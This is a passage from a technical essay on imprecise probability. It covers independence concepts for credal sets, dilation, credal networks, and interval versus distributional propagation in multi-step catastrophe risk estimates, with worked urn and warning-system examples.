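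Under unknown interaction, the analyst knows the range for each urn and assumes nothing about how the draws are related. For example, someone might have numbered the balls and taken the same number from both urns. The credal set therefore contains a distribution in which each ball is red half the time and the colours always match, and another in which they never match, so the probability of drawing the same colour can be anywhere in [0, 1].

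Random set independence applies if the draws are independent but leave part of the outcome undecided. In the example, the balls of unknown colour are now blank. After two independent draws, somebody paints any blank ball red or white by an unknown procedure, and may coordinate the colours if both balls are blank. A match is certain when both balls are already red (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15) or both already white (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), so the lower probability of a match is 0.21. A mismatch is certain with the same total probability, so the upper probability of a match is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79.

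Epistemic irrelevance means that learning the colour of the first ball leaves the bounds on the second unchanged, though the probability itself may change within them. Couso and colleagues illustrate this with a third urn, which has the same known contents as the second but possibly a different mix among its unknown balls. If the first ball is red, the next draw comes from the second urn, and if it is white, from the third. In both cases, the probability that the next ball is red lies in [0.3, 0.7]. If the second urn is 70% red and the third 70% white, the two colours match 70% of the time, but if the second is 30% red and the third 30% white, they match only 30% of the time.

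This relation works in one direction only. If someone sees only the second ball, her range for the first widens from [0.5, 0.8] to [0.3, 0.903], whichever colour she sees. This widening is an instance of dilation.

Epistemic independence requires irrelevance in both directions, which rules out some of those distributions but not all the dependent ones. The highest probability of a match is 40/59, or about 0.68, and the lowest is 19/59, or about 0.32. The distribution that gives the highest makes the second ball red 70% of the time after a red first ball and only 37% of the time after a white one. Both figures are inside [0.3, 0.7], so the first ball's color doesn't change the bounds for the second.

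Strong independence is the most demanding of the five. The joint credal set comes from multiplying each possible distribution for one urn by each possible distribution for the other. This fits when each urn has a definite composition that the analyst doesn't know and the draws are unrelated. The probability of a match is highest, at 0.62, when both urns are as red as possible (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and lowest, at 0.38, when the first is as red as possible and the second is as white as possible.

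| Definition | Same colour | Both red |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | [0, 1] | [0, 0.7] |
| Random set independence | [0.21, 0.79] | [0.15, 0.56] |
| Epistemic irrelevance | [0.30, 0.70] | [0.15, 0.56] |
| Epistemic independence | [0.32, 0.68] | [0.15, 0.56] |
| Strong independence | [0.38, 0.62] | [0.15, 0.56] |

The last column matters most for risk chains. Couso and colleagues show that, for a plain conjunction, every definition except unknown interaction gives the product of the lower ends as the lower bound and the product of the upper ends as the upper bound. Unknown interaction gives the Boole–Fréchet bounds. So an analyst who multiplies the ranges of two steps she considers unrelated has to be confident that one of the four stronger definitions applies, but she doesn't have to decide which.

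The choice of what "unrelated" means starts to matter when the question isn't whether all the events happen together. If "red" stands for "the warning system works", an operator may want to know how often two systems will contradict each other. The bounds on a mismatch happen to be the same as those on a match in every row of the table, so the answer could be [0.38, 0.62] or [0.21, 0.79], depending on the meaning chosen. The probability of a match or a mismatch is a sum of two products that contain the same uncertain quantities, so its bounds depend on whether the analyst lets a quantity take a different value in each product.

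### Which definition applies without an urn

Couso, Moral and Walley agree that strong independence fits draws from urns, because each urn has a composition and the draws are physically separate. They disagree about cases with no known random mechanism, which include most steps in a catastrophe estimate, such as "the government ignores the warning".

Walley expects epistemic independence and irrelevance to be the most widely applicable in such cases. These concepts describe only what a person would be willing to bet before and after learning something, so they don't require her to believe in hidden true probabilities. Couso and Moral think that strong independence can apply even here if causally unrelated processes produce the two outcomes. All three accept that nobody has justified strong independence in terms of betting behaviour without first assuming ordinary independence. The journal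 version of their survey, *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (2000), names both strong and epistemic independence as the most frequently applicable, without choosing between them.

Cozman's review is closer to Walley's view. It describes the epistemic definitions as the most intuitive for credal sets that include all averages of their members, and strong independence as the hardest to justify. But strong independence makes good sense for an analyst who thinks there is one right distribution and doesn't know it. Many people who estimate risks seem to think this way when they say that the "true" probability is somewhere in a range. For an analyst who regards her intervals as limits on what she would bet, the weaker definition is the more honest choice, and in the urn example it widens her interval by only a few percentage points at each end.

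### When the same unknown affects two steps

Strong independence allows every combination of urn compositions. Couso and colleagues then rule out most of them by adding that the seven balls of unknown colour, three in the first urn and four in the second, are all the same colour. The draws are still independent, but if the first urn has 8 red balls, the second must have 7, and if the first has 5, the second must have 3.

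The probability that the first ball is white and the second red is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if the unknown balls are red, and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if they are white. Without the extra information, it could be as low as 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 or as high as 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The range therefore narrows from [0.06, 0.35] to [0.14, 0.15], although the analyst has learned nothing new about either urn on its own. The range for the probability that both balls are the same colour narrows less, from [0.38, 0.62] to [0.50, 0.62].

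A milder link arises when two steps have the same unknown probability. Couso and colleagues describe two urns that both fit the description of the first one and contain equal numbers of red balls. The probability of drawing "white, then red" is between 0.16 and 0.25, compared with between 0.1 and 0.4 if the compositions could differ. The equivalent in a risk estimate would be two safeguards of the same untested design.

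The probability estimates for two events can be so closely linked that observing whether one event happens tells us whether the other does. If the twenty balls are either all red or all white, two draws are independent given either composition, because each outcome is certain. But someone who doesn't know the composition can learn the colour of both balls by seeing one.

*Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals* (Ferson and Kreinovich, 2006) defines dependence between two intervals as any restriction on which values can occur together. Two quantities rise together in proportion along their intervals under perfect dependence, while one rises as the other falls under opposite dependence.

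The first two steps of the invented chain can show the effect. Suppose step 1 is a false alarm and step 2 is that someone acts on it, and the analyst doesn't know how sensitive the sensors are. More sensitive sensors cause more false alarms, but the operators trust each one less. Let t run from 0 for the least sensitive sensors to 1 for the most sensitive. If the two probabilities move in opposite directions along a straight line, they are

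p₁ = 0.2 + 0.4t and p₂ = 0.5 − 0.4t

and their product is 0.1 + 0.12t − 0.16t². At t = 0 the product is 0.10, and at t = 1 it is 0.06. But the maximum is between them, at t = 0.375, where both probabilities are 0.35 and the product is 0.1225. The range for the two steps is therefore [0.06, 0.1225] and not [0.02, 0.30].

Checking only the ends of the line would have given [0.06, 0.10], which is too narrow. Ferson and Kreinovich give a more extreme example, in which they multiply a quantity in [0, 1] by one in [1, 11] under opposite dependence. The products at the two ends are 0 and 1, but the largest possible product is 3.025. Ordinary interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 11.

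A real link between the steps would usually be looser than a straight line. Ferson and Kreinovich propose a family of dependences that exclude only the most implausible pairs of values. The one halfway between no restriction and full opposition can be applied to the same two steps, and it excludes pairs in which both values are near their lower ends or both are near their upper ends.

| Link between the estimates for steps 1 and 2 | Range for both steps | Endpoint ratio |
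|---|---|---|
| None | [0.02, 0.30] | 15 |
| Halfway to full opposition | [0.04, 0.2025] | 5.1 |
| Full opposition | [0.06, 0.1225] | 2.0 |
| Full positive linkage | [0.02, 0.30] | 15 |

With full opposition, and steps 3 and 4 free to vary as before, the bounds on the whole chain become 0.0009 and 0.055. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower falls from 450 to 61. The range still contains 0.01, the probability at which the safeguard from the earlier example becomes worth its cost.

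Full positive linkage changes neither end. If one contractor's quality pushes both probabilities up or down together, both can be at their lower ends at once, or both at their upper ends, and the bounds depend only on those two combinations. What the link removes is the mixed pairs, which gave results in the middle of the range anyway. (For an analyst who averages over a distribution of values, positive linkage does raise the average of the product, through the covariance.)

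So an analyst who works only with bounds should look for links that make one step's probability lower when another's is higher. She needs a reason to believe such a link exists, because assuming one that doesn't makes the range too narrow. In the sensor example, operators might not trust sensitive sensors any less.

### Credal networks

Larger problems need a record of which variables directly influence which others. A Bayesian network shows this in a diagram, with arrows to each variable from those that directly influence it. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those other variables' values. A credal network replaces the single probabilities in the tables with credal sets. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, explains that the meaning of a missing arrow then depends on how independence is defined, and that the two main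 definitions are strong independence and epistemic irrelevance.

Cozman's *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* gives an example with four yes-or-no variables, W, X, Y and Z, each of which directly influences only the next. The process continues whichever way each variable turns out, unlike a risk chain.

| Variable | Probability of yes | If the previous variable is |
|---|---|---|
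| W | [0.2, 0.3] | (none) |
| X | [0.1, 0.2] | yes |
| X | [0.8, 0.9] | no |
| Y | [0.4, 0.5] | yes |
| Y | [0.5, 0.6] | no |
| Z | [0.7, 0.8] | yes |
| Z | [0.1, 0.2] | no |

The bounds on Z come from calculating the bounds for each variable along the row in turn. X is least likely when W is most likely, which gives a lower bound of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. Its upper bound is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76. The same calculation gives [0.424, 0.541] for Y and [0.354, 0.525] for Z. The upper bound for Z is only about 1.5 times the lower bound, because Z can happen by several routes and a high value for one variable partly offsets another.

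Finding bounds for an arbitrary question is harder. Under strong independence, a computer can try every combination of interval endpoints, and the seven intervals here give 128 combinations. Cozman reports that under epistemic independence, the credal set for this small network has more than six million corners.

The weaker definitions aren't always harder to compute with, however. De Bock shows that under epistemic irrelevance, the bounds can be found by linear programming, which minimises or maximises a sum subject to linear constraints. The problem grows exponentially with the network, but it often splits into small pieces that a computer can solve one after another.

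*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) compares how hard it is to compute probability bounds under two assumptions, epistemic irrelevance and strong independence. If each variable is directly influenced by at most one other, the time needed under epistemic irrelevance grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the network, while the problem under strong independence is NP-hard even if each variable has only three possible values. Once variables can have several direct influences, the problem is NP-hard under both assumptions.

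Mauá and colleagues also show that, in a simple chain of variables, the two definitions give the same answer if the evidence comes earlier in the chain than the variable in question, but can give different answers if it comes later. The choice of definition therefore doesn't matter to someone predicting the end of a chain from its beginning, but it can matter to someone who sees a late warning sign and wants to know whether an early step has already happened.

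Reasoning from evidence back to its cause uses Bayes' rule. For the simplest case of the rule, *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) proves that the updated probability of a hypothesis rises with its prior probability and with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and falls with the probability of the evidence if it is false. The exact bounds therefore come from the endpoints of the intervals for these three probabilities. Suppose the prior is in [0.4, 0.6], and the probability of the evidence is in [0.8, 0.9] if the hypothesis is true and [0.1, 0.2] if it is false. The updated probability is then between 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73 and 0.54/0.58 ≈ 0.93.

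Standard credal networks let every interval vary separately, so they omit links between estimates unless the analyst adds them. She can do this by making the shared unknown a separate variable. In the urn example, that variable is the colour of the seven unknown balls, with a probability of red anywhere from 0 to 1, and each draw depends on it. "White, then red" has a probability of 0.14 if the seven balls are red and 0.15 if they are white, so every mixture of the two is in [0.14, 0.15]. The network reproduces the narrow range without the analyst having to specify how likely either colour is.

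## When learning about one stage makes the estimate less precise

An analyst with a credal set can take in new evidence by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and recalculating the lowest and highest probabilities. The new range may be wider than the old one. A surprising discovery can make anyone less sure, but with a credal set the range sometimes widens whatever the analyst discovers. In those cases, she knows before she looks that her estimate will become less precise.

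Statisticians call this dilation. An experiment dilates an event A if every possible result B lowers the lower probability of A and raises its upper probability:

lower P(A | B) < lower P(A) ≤ upper P(A) < upper P(A | B)

Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* works through the standard example, which comes from Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Each toss on its own has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. The probability that both land heads can be anything from 0, if the tosses never match, to 1/2, if they always do. Now suppose the second toss lands heads. The probability that the first did too is the probability of two heads divided by 1/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the second toss lands tails, the same calculation again gives [0, 1], so either result changes the estimate for the first toss from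 exactly 1/2 to a completely uninformative interval.

### A warning that could mean anything

Less extreme numbers can have the same effect. Suppose the probability of a warning before an attack is 0.5, and the probability that the response fails is 0.2. Both figures come from long records, but separate agencies kept the records, so nobody knows how often warnings and failures coincide. By the Boole–Fréchet bounds, the probability of both a warning and a failure is between 0 and 0.2.

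| Probability of "warning and failure" | Failure, given a warning | Failure, given no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The true value would be near the top row if a warning gives the crew time to prepare, but near the bottom row if warnings come mainly before the largest attacks, which overwhelm any response.

The probability of failure was exactly 0.2, but it becomes [0, 0.4] whether or not the warning comes. The two conditional probabilities always average 0.2, because a warning is as likely as not, but the analyst doesn't know which result makes failure more likely.

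### The role of correlation

Two events are positively correlated under a distribution if learning that one happened raises the probability of the other, and negatively correlated if it lowers that probability. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) proved the main theorems linking correlation to dilation, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) reviews them.

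One theorem guarantees dilation if, for each result B, A and B are negatively correlated under some distribution that gives A its lowest prior probability, and positively correlated under some distribution that gives A its highest. Conditioning on B then moves the probability of A below the old lower bound under the first distribution and above the old upper bound under the second. In the warning example, every distribution gives failure a probability of 0.2, which is both the lowest and the highest value, so one distribution with each kind of correlation is enough for each result.

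Other theorems give necessary conditions for dilation. A and B must be negatively correlated under every distribution that reaches the new lower bound, and positively correlated under every distribution that reaches the new upper bound. If the credal set includes its boundary and all averages of its members, it must contain a distribution under which A and B are independent.

An analyst can therefore prevent dilation by finding out the direction of the dependence, even if she can't measure its strength. Suppose she learns that warnings help, and that the probability of "warning and failure" is at most 0.09. The probability of failure is then in [0, 0.18] after a warning and [0.22, 0.4] without one. A range has still replaced her single number, but a warning now clearly lowers the probability of failure.

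Seidenfeld and Wasserman gave a condition that guarantees dilation but isn't necessary for it, and others that are necessary but not sufficient. Pedersen and Wheeler tried to find a condition that is both. They proposed that dilation occurs exactly when, for each result B, all the distributions *close* to the new lower bound make A and B negatively correlated, and all those close to the new upper bound make them positively correlated.

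Dilation implies this condition, but the converse is false. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) gives a counterexample using a credal set made of two distributions and their averages.

| Probability of | First distribution | Second distribution | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.625] |
| A, given B | 0.273 | 0.833 | [0.273, 0.833] |
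| A, given not B | 0.923 | 0.056 | [0.056, 0.923] |

The correlations follow the proposed pattern. For instance, the lowest probability of A given B comes from the first distribution, where B lowers the probability of A from 0.625 to 0.273. But 0.273 is above 0.25, the old lower bound for the whole set, so B doesn't dilate A. Correlation compares a distribution's new probability for A with its own old one, whereas dilation compares it with the lowest and highest old values in the set.

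Nielsen and Stewart had already sent the example to Pedersen and Wheeler, who accepted it. In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, Pedersen and Wheeler (2019) point out that dilation does occur in the other direction, since learning whether A happened widens the range for B from [0.25, 0.46] to [0.20, 0.83] or [0.06, 0.89]. Because correlation is symmetric and dilation isn't, no condition that uses only correlations could have worked. Their repaired theorem replaces each distribution's own prior for A with the bounds of the whole set. It is correct but comes close to restating the definition of dilation. The 1993 theorems are more useful to an analyst with a real problem, because she can often judge the direction of a dependence without calculating any bounds.

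### Learning the steps of a chain in order

When the analyst learns that a step in a risk chain has happened, her range for the catastrophe usually gets wider too, but this is not dilation. If step 1 of the invented chain happens, she drops its factor from the product, and [0.0003, 0.135] becomes [0.0015, 0.225]. The new range is wider in absolute terms, but both ends have risen, and the ratio of the upper end to the lower has fallen from 450 to 150. If step 1 doesn't happen, the probability of catastrophe is zero.

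There is a general reason why learning the first stage can't dilate an estimate like this. Let the first stage have results B₁ to Bₖ, and let the probability of A after result Bᵢ lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Suppose the analyst allows every combination of a distribution over the results with a value from each of these ranges. If the results have probabilities m₁ to mₖ, the probability of A is the average of its values after each result, weighted by the m's. It is smallest when each value is at its lower end, so

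lower P(A) = m₁l₁ + m₂l₂ + … + mₖlₖ

for whichever allowed weights make the sum smallest. Dilation would require lower P(A) to be larger than every one of the l's. But lower P(A) is a weighted average of the l's, and an average can't be larger than all the numbers in it.

In the warning example, l₁ and l₂ are both 0, yet the lower probability of failure beforehand is 0.2. The proof doesn't apply because the two conditional probabilities can't vary independently. If one is 0, the other must be 0.4.

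*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) calls a credal set "rectangular" if it contains every combination of its first-stage and conditional distributions. Multiplying the ends of a risk chain's intervals already assumes such a set. For someone who follows the maxmin rule at every stage, dynamic consistency means that if she will prefer one plan to another whatever she learns next, she already prefers it now. Epstein and Schneider prove that this consistency requires a rectangular set, updated by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution.

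A rectangular set also prevents distention, another way for uncertainty to grow, when someone learns the first stage. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen say that a set distends if the largest disagreement between any two of its distributions about any event grows whatever the result. In their example, it grows from 0.10 to either 0.17 or 0.11, although no single event dilates. In a rectangular set, combining the two most distant conditional distributions after each result with the same first-stage distribution gives two distributions that are also in the set. The largest disagreement between these two is the average of the largest disagreements after each result, so at least one result must leave the set's largest disagreement no greater than before.

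### Evidence that can still dilate a risk chain

If one possible result of an observation rules out the catastrophe, the observation can't dilate the catastrophe's probability. Seeing whether a step happens therefore never causes dilation. Dilation can come from indirect evidence, such as an inspection, a near miss or an intelligence report, that leaves the catastrophe possible whatever the result.

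Suppose an inspector's report is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, and the analyst does not know how the report relates to the catastrophe. The probability of both an unfavourable report and a catastrophe is between 0 and 0.135. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of an unfavourable report, gives a range of [0, 0.27] for the probability of catastrophe given that report. A favourable report gives the same range, so either way the report dilates (widens) the estimate for the whole chain from [0.0003, 0.135] to [0, 0.27].

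But an analyst usually knows something about an inspector's reliability. Suppose the first three steps have happened and the report is about the safeguard whose failure is step 4. That failure has a probability in [0.05, 0.5].

| Unfavourable report, if the safeguard will fail | Unfavourable report, if it will hold | Step 4 after an unfavourable report | Step 4 after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
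| [0.8, 0.9] | [0.1, 0.2] | [0.17, 0.90] | [0.006, 0.20] |
| [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.02, 0.70] | [0.02, 0.70] |

The competent inspector in the top row doesn't cause dilation, because an unfavourable report raises the probability under every allowed distribution. The resulting range is wide, but it has moved upwards. The inspector in the bottom row might be informative, useless or systematically wrong, so either report dilates the estimate.

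The credal set in the bottom row is rectangular for someone who sees whether the safeguard fails and then reads the report, but the analyst reads the report first. Epstein and Schneider stress that a set can be rectangular for one order of learning and not for another. An estimate that does not lose precision when the steps are learned in order can therefore still lose it when a clue about a later step arrives early.

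Wasserman and Seidenfeld have a more general result about evidence with known likelihoods. An analyst assigns a fixed probability to each of several hypotheses but leaves the details within each one open. A hypothesis's probability can't dilate if some possible observation is more likely under every version of that hypothesis than under every version of its rivals. Suppose she divides the possible failure rates of a machine into ten equal bins, gives each bin a probability of 0.1, and runs the machine once. By their formula, only the two middle bins dilate, and only slightly. The probability that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.5 goes from 0.1 to [0.074, 0.109] if the machine fails and [0.093, 0.130] if it works. With more and narrower bins, the part of the scale where dilation occurs shrinks towards zero.

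When Wasserman and Seidenfeld wrote, nobody had measured how often dilation affects the events people care about, and they advised statisticians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it. They did know of cases outside textbooks. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann had encountered dilation in work on expert systems and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

### Is free information worth having?

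That suggestion conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. For someone who has a single probability distribution and maximises expected utility, deciding after seeing free information is at least as good on average as deciding before. This is because she can choose the best act for each result, and if the information is useless, she can still do what she would have done without it.

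The warning example shows how the theorem can fail with a credal set. Suppose a failed response causes a loss of 100 units, and a backup that costs 30 units prevents the loss. Before the analyst knows whether there is a warning, the expected loss without the backup is 20 under every distribution, so she doesn't buy it. Once she learns whether there is a warning, the worst-case expected loss without the backup is 40 in either case, so she buys it under the maxmin rule. She then spends 30 units to avoid an expected loss that she had put at exactly 20. She would do better to pay up to 10 units not to be told. Kadane and colleagues called such payments "negative tuition", as Stewart and Nielsen mention.

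Some philosophers reject credal sets altogether because of dilation. The best-known argument is Roger White's coin game, and *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) gives an early account of it. Suppose you have no idea whether a statement q is true, so your range for its probability is [0, 1]. A friend who knows the answer writes "q" on one side of a fair coin and "not q" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with "q" showing. It has landed heads if and only if q is true, so you must now give heads and q the same probability. White argues that seeing "q" is no evidence about whether q is true and, since the coin is fair, no evidence about heads either. If heads stays at 1/2, then q must be at 1/2 too, and must have been there all along. If you keep the range [0, 1] for q instead, your probability for heads must widen from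 1/2 to [0, 1], and the same would have happened if "not q" had come up.

Pedersen and Wheeler reply that arguments of this sort treat events as independent when the credal set doesn't make them independent. Someone who gave q a probability of 90% would be right to give heads 90% after seeing "q", although the coin is fair, and someone who gave q 10% would be right to give heads 10%. The visible side is irrelevant to heads only if q has a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the conclusion White wanted to reach. I think this reply succeeds against the argument from the coin's fairness, but it doesn't make negative tuition any more attractive.

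In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey extends White's puzzle using Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, the principle says that a person who knows what she will believe once she has learned more should believe it already. A player of the coin game knows that her range for heads will soon be [0, 1], so by this principle it should be [0, 1] before the toss, even though she knows the coin is fair. Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise probabilities must either give a good reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

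Defenders could apply the principle to each distribution separately. In every row of the warning table, the earlier probability of failure is the average of its two possible later values, as the principle requires. Only the range as a whole violates the principle. This answer will satisfy someone who thinks one of the distributions is the right one, but perhaps not someone who regards the range itself as the belief.

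A comment by the statistician Constantinos Goutis, printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, offers a simpler explanation of dilation. The analyst knew little from the start about how the two events were related, and a precise figure for one of them made this hard to see. In the warning example, the probability of "warning and failure" could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 before anyone listened for a warning. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agree that conditioning reveals this ignorance rather than creates it, but they add that Wasserman finds the consequences of dilation for rational preference unacceptable.

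The disagreement has since extended to the theory of belief revision, which studies how people should change their beliefs when they learn something. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) shows that conditioning can violate two of that theory's standard postulates, because it can make a person's beliefs less precise even when the new information is consistent with everything she believed. According to the paper, the postulates may not always be compelling, or conditioning may not be a reasonable way to revise imprecise beliefs.

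### Other ways to update

An analyst can avoid dilation by using a single distribution from the start. White favours the principle of indifference, and others choose the maximum entropy distribution, which adds the least information to the known constraints. In the warning example, maximum entropy makes warnings and failures independent, so the probability of failure stays at 0.2. However, this independence is an assumption that the records don't establish.

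Henry Kyburg's theory allows imprecise estimates but always uses the most precise one available. The overall failure rate of 0.2 is more precise than [0, 0.4], so the analyst ignores the warning. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this policy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. They also describe Grünwald and Halpern's proposal to test first whether updating a particular hypothesis on a particular piece of evidence is worthwhile in expectation. Selective updating makes sense if the analyst has no idea what a warning means, but it could lead her to discard useful evidence because its strength is hard to estimate.

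Epstein and Schneider enlarge the credal set until it is rectangular. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the same operation as adding experts to a group. In the warning example, the smallest rectangular set gives failure an initial probability of [0, 0.4]. The analyst buys the backup immediately and never changes her mind, but she gives up the well-supported figure of 0.2. One of the added experts would consider failure impossible with or without a warning, despite a long record in which one response in five failed.

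Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this kind of drawback using Ellsberg's urn, with green balls in place of yellow. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, and they let the probability of blue range from 1/6 to 1/2. If someone will first learn whether the ball is green, the probability of red ranges from 0.2 to 0.56 in the smallest rectangular set. A person who follows the maxmin rule then prefers a bet on "red or green" to one on "blue or green", the reverse of the usual choice. They regard dynamic consistency as problematic in this case, but natural in most economic models, where people form their beliefs one period at a time.

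Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's robust control model updates the set around the plan the person chose at the start. Epstein and Schneider explain that this keeps her from abandoning that plan later, but that her preferences between other plans can still reverse.

The analyst can also keep Bayes' rule and the original set, and choose a complete plan before she learns anything. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) values information this way, comparing the best plan that can respond to it with the best fixed act. The method gives four plans for the backup.

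| Plan | Expected loss, including the backup |
|---|---|
| Never buy | 20 |
| Always buy | 30 |
| Buy only after a warning | [15, 35] |
| Buy only if there is no warning | [15, 35] |

The maxmin rule selects "never buy", so the warning is worth nothing to her. Its value can't be negative, because she can always plan to ignore it. She therefore has no reason to pay to avoid it, but she has to stick to her plan after hearing the warning, when the worst case looks like 40.

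Iskandar also recommends calculating the value of the information under each distribution in the set. For the warning, the value ranges from 0, if warnings and failures are independent, to 5 units, if failures happen only with a warning or only without one. Merging the two agencies' records would show her where in that range the true value lies, and whether a warning is a reason for or against buying the backup.

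## Intervals compared with probability distributions over the steps

An analyst willing to say which values in a range are more plausible can give each step a second-order distribution instead of an interval. She then gets a distribution for the product that is usually much narrower than the range from multiplying the endpoints of the intervals. Critics object that the extra precision often comes from the distributions she chose and not from anything she knew.

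Data can sometimes supply the distribution. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists 3 failures in 713 trials for explosive valves and 214 failures in 75,452 trials for emergency diesel generators. Starting from a uniform distribution and applying Bayes' rule gives a 90% range for the failure probability of 0.0019 to 0.011 for the valves and 0.0025 to 0.0032 for the generators. A step such as whether a government ignores a warning has no trial data, so its distribution has to come from judgment. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits a distribution to the spread of experts' answers, and so treats disagreement between people as one person's uncertainty.

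### Multiplying distributions

The usual way to multiply distributions is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each step from that step's distribution, multiplies the values and records the product. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded products approximate the distribution of the true product.

The mean doesn't require a simulation. Let X and Y be the uncertain probabilities of two steps, with means E[X] and E[Y]. Their covariance is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]), and multiplying out the brackets gives

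E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

If the two estimates are independent, their covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means. The same is true for any number of independent steps.

Suppose the analyst gives each step of the invented chain a uniform distribution over its interval. The means are the midpoints, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.275, and their product is 0.0198. This is 66 times the lower bound of 0.0003 and about a seventh of the upper bound of 0.135. About 90% of the simulated products fall between 0.003 and 0.053. The top of this range is about 17 times the bottom, compared with 450 times for the full interval. The range is narrower because a product is near 0.135 only when all four draws are near their upper ends, which rarely happens.

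It happens more often if the estimates are linked. If the first two probabilities rise and fall together, their covariance is 0.013, and the mean for the two steps rises from 0.12 to 0.133. If one rises as the other falls, the mean drops to 0.107. When all four rise and fall together, the mean for the whole chain is 0.035 and the 90% range runs from 0.0006 to 0.116, a ratio of more than 180. So most of the narrowing came from assuming independent errors, and much less came from the uniform shape.

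### Square-root growth and linear growth

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it easier to see how the spread grows with the number of steps. With intervals, the widths on the log scale add up, so n equally wide steps give n times the width of one. With independent distributions, the variances on the log scale add up, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, grows only with √n.

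The comparison can be calculated exactly if each step has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Choi (2018) notes in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution* that a product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal. If each of n steps has an interval spanning a factor of R, multiplying the intervals gives a range spanning a factor of Rⁿ. If the steps are independent lognormals whose 90% ranges each span a factor of R, the 90% range of their product spans a factor of R to the power √n. The following figures are for R = 10.

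| Steps | Ratio from intervals | Ratio of the 90% range, independent lognormals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 1,450 |
| 25 | 10²⁵ | 100,000 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The ends of an interval are hard limits, whereas a 90% range leaves out a tenth of the distribution, and the true value may be in that tenth.

Whether the estimates are independent matters far more. If the logarithms of the ten estimates have a pairwise correlation of only 0.2, the ratio rises from 1,450 to about 196,000. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10 billion again. With any fixed positive correlation, the spread on a logarithmic scale eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for intervals.

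A lognormal distribution also has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. If a step's 90% range is [0.05, 0.5], the lognormal puts 0.4% of its weight on values above 1, and if the range is [0.1, 1], it puts 5%. This is harmless for components that fail once in a thousand uses, but it matters more for the likelier steps of a catastrophe. The analyst can cut the distribution off at 1 or use one confined to values between 0 and 1, for example the beta distribution. The square-root rule for the 90% range is then only approximate.

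### Why the median falls and the mean does not

Suppose two independent steps each have a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and the analyst considers both values equally likely. The product then has a 25% chance of being 0.01, a 50% chance of being 0.09 and a 25% chance of being 0.81. Its mean is 0.25, the same as if the analyst were sure that each probability was 0.5. Its median is only 0.09, because the product is small unless both probabilities are high. The mean is much higher than the median because it includes the possibility that the product is 0.81.

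For lognormal distributions there is a formula. If each of n independent steps has a standard deviation of σ on the natural log scale,

median of product = mean of product × e^(−nσ²/2)

In the ten-step example, σ is about 0.70, so the mean is nearly 12 times the median and about 87% of the draws fall below the mean. The gap between mean and median is smaller for the invented chain with uniform distributions, where the median is about 0.015 and the mean is 0.0198.

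Uncertainty doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe less likely, because the effect of widening the distributions depends on what the analyst holds fixed. If she keeps each distribution's mean fixed, the median of the product falls. If she keeps each median fixed, the median of the lognormal product stays the same and its mean rises. So it matters whether an expert who answers "10%" is giving the mean or the median of the probabilities she considers possible, and survey researchers seldom ask which. The choice between mean and median also underlies disputes about simulations of AI risk and of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy.

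Nuclear regulators use the mean. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments says that the agency's safety goals are meant to be compared with mean values, and that the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles in reactor studies. A regulator who used the median would therefore compare a lower number with the same goal. Multiplying the ends of an interval does propagate it through a risk model, so the guidance is wrong, taken literally, when it says that an interval "will not lend itself to propagation." But an interval can't supply the mean that the agency needs.

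### When one unknown affects several components

Reactor risk analysts call the covariance term the state-of-knowledge correlation. George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan described it in 1981, and the NRC's guidance uses their data in an example where a system fails only if two motor-operated valves both fail to open.

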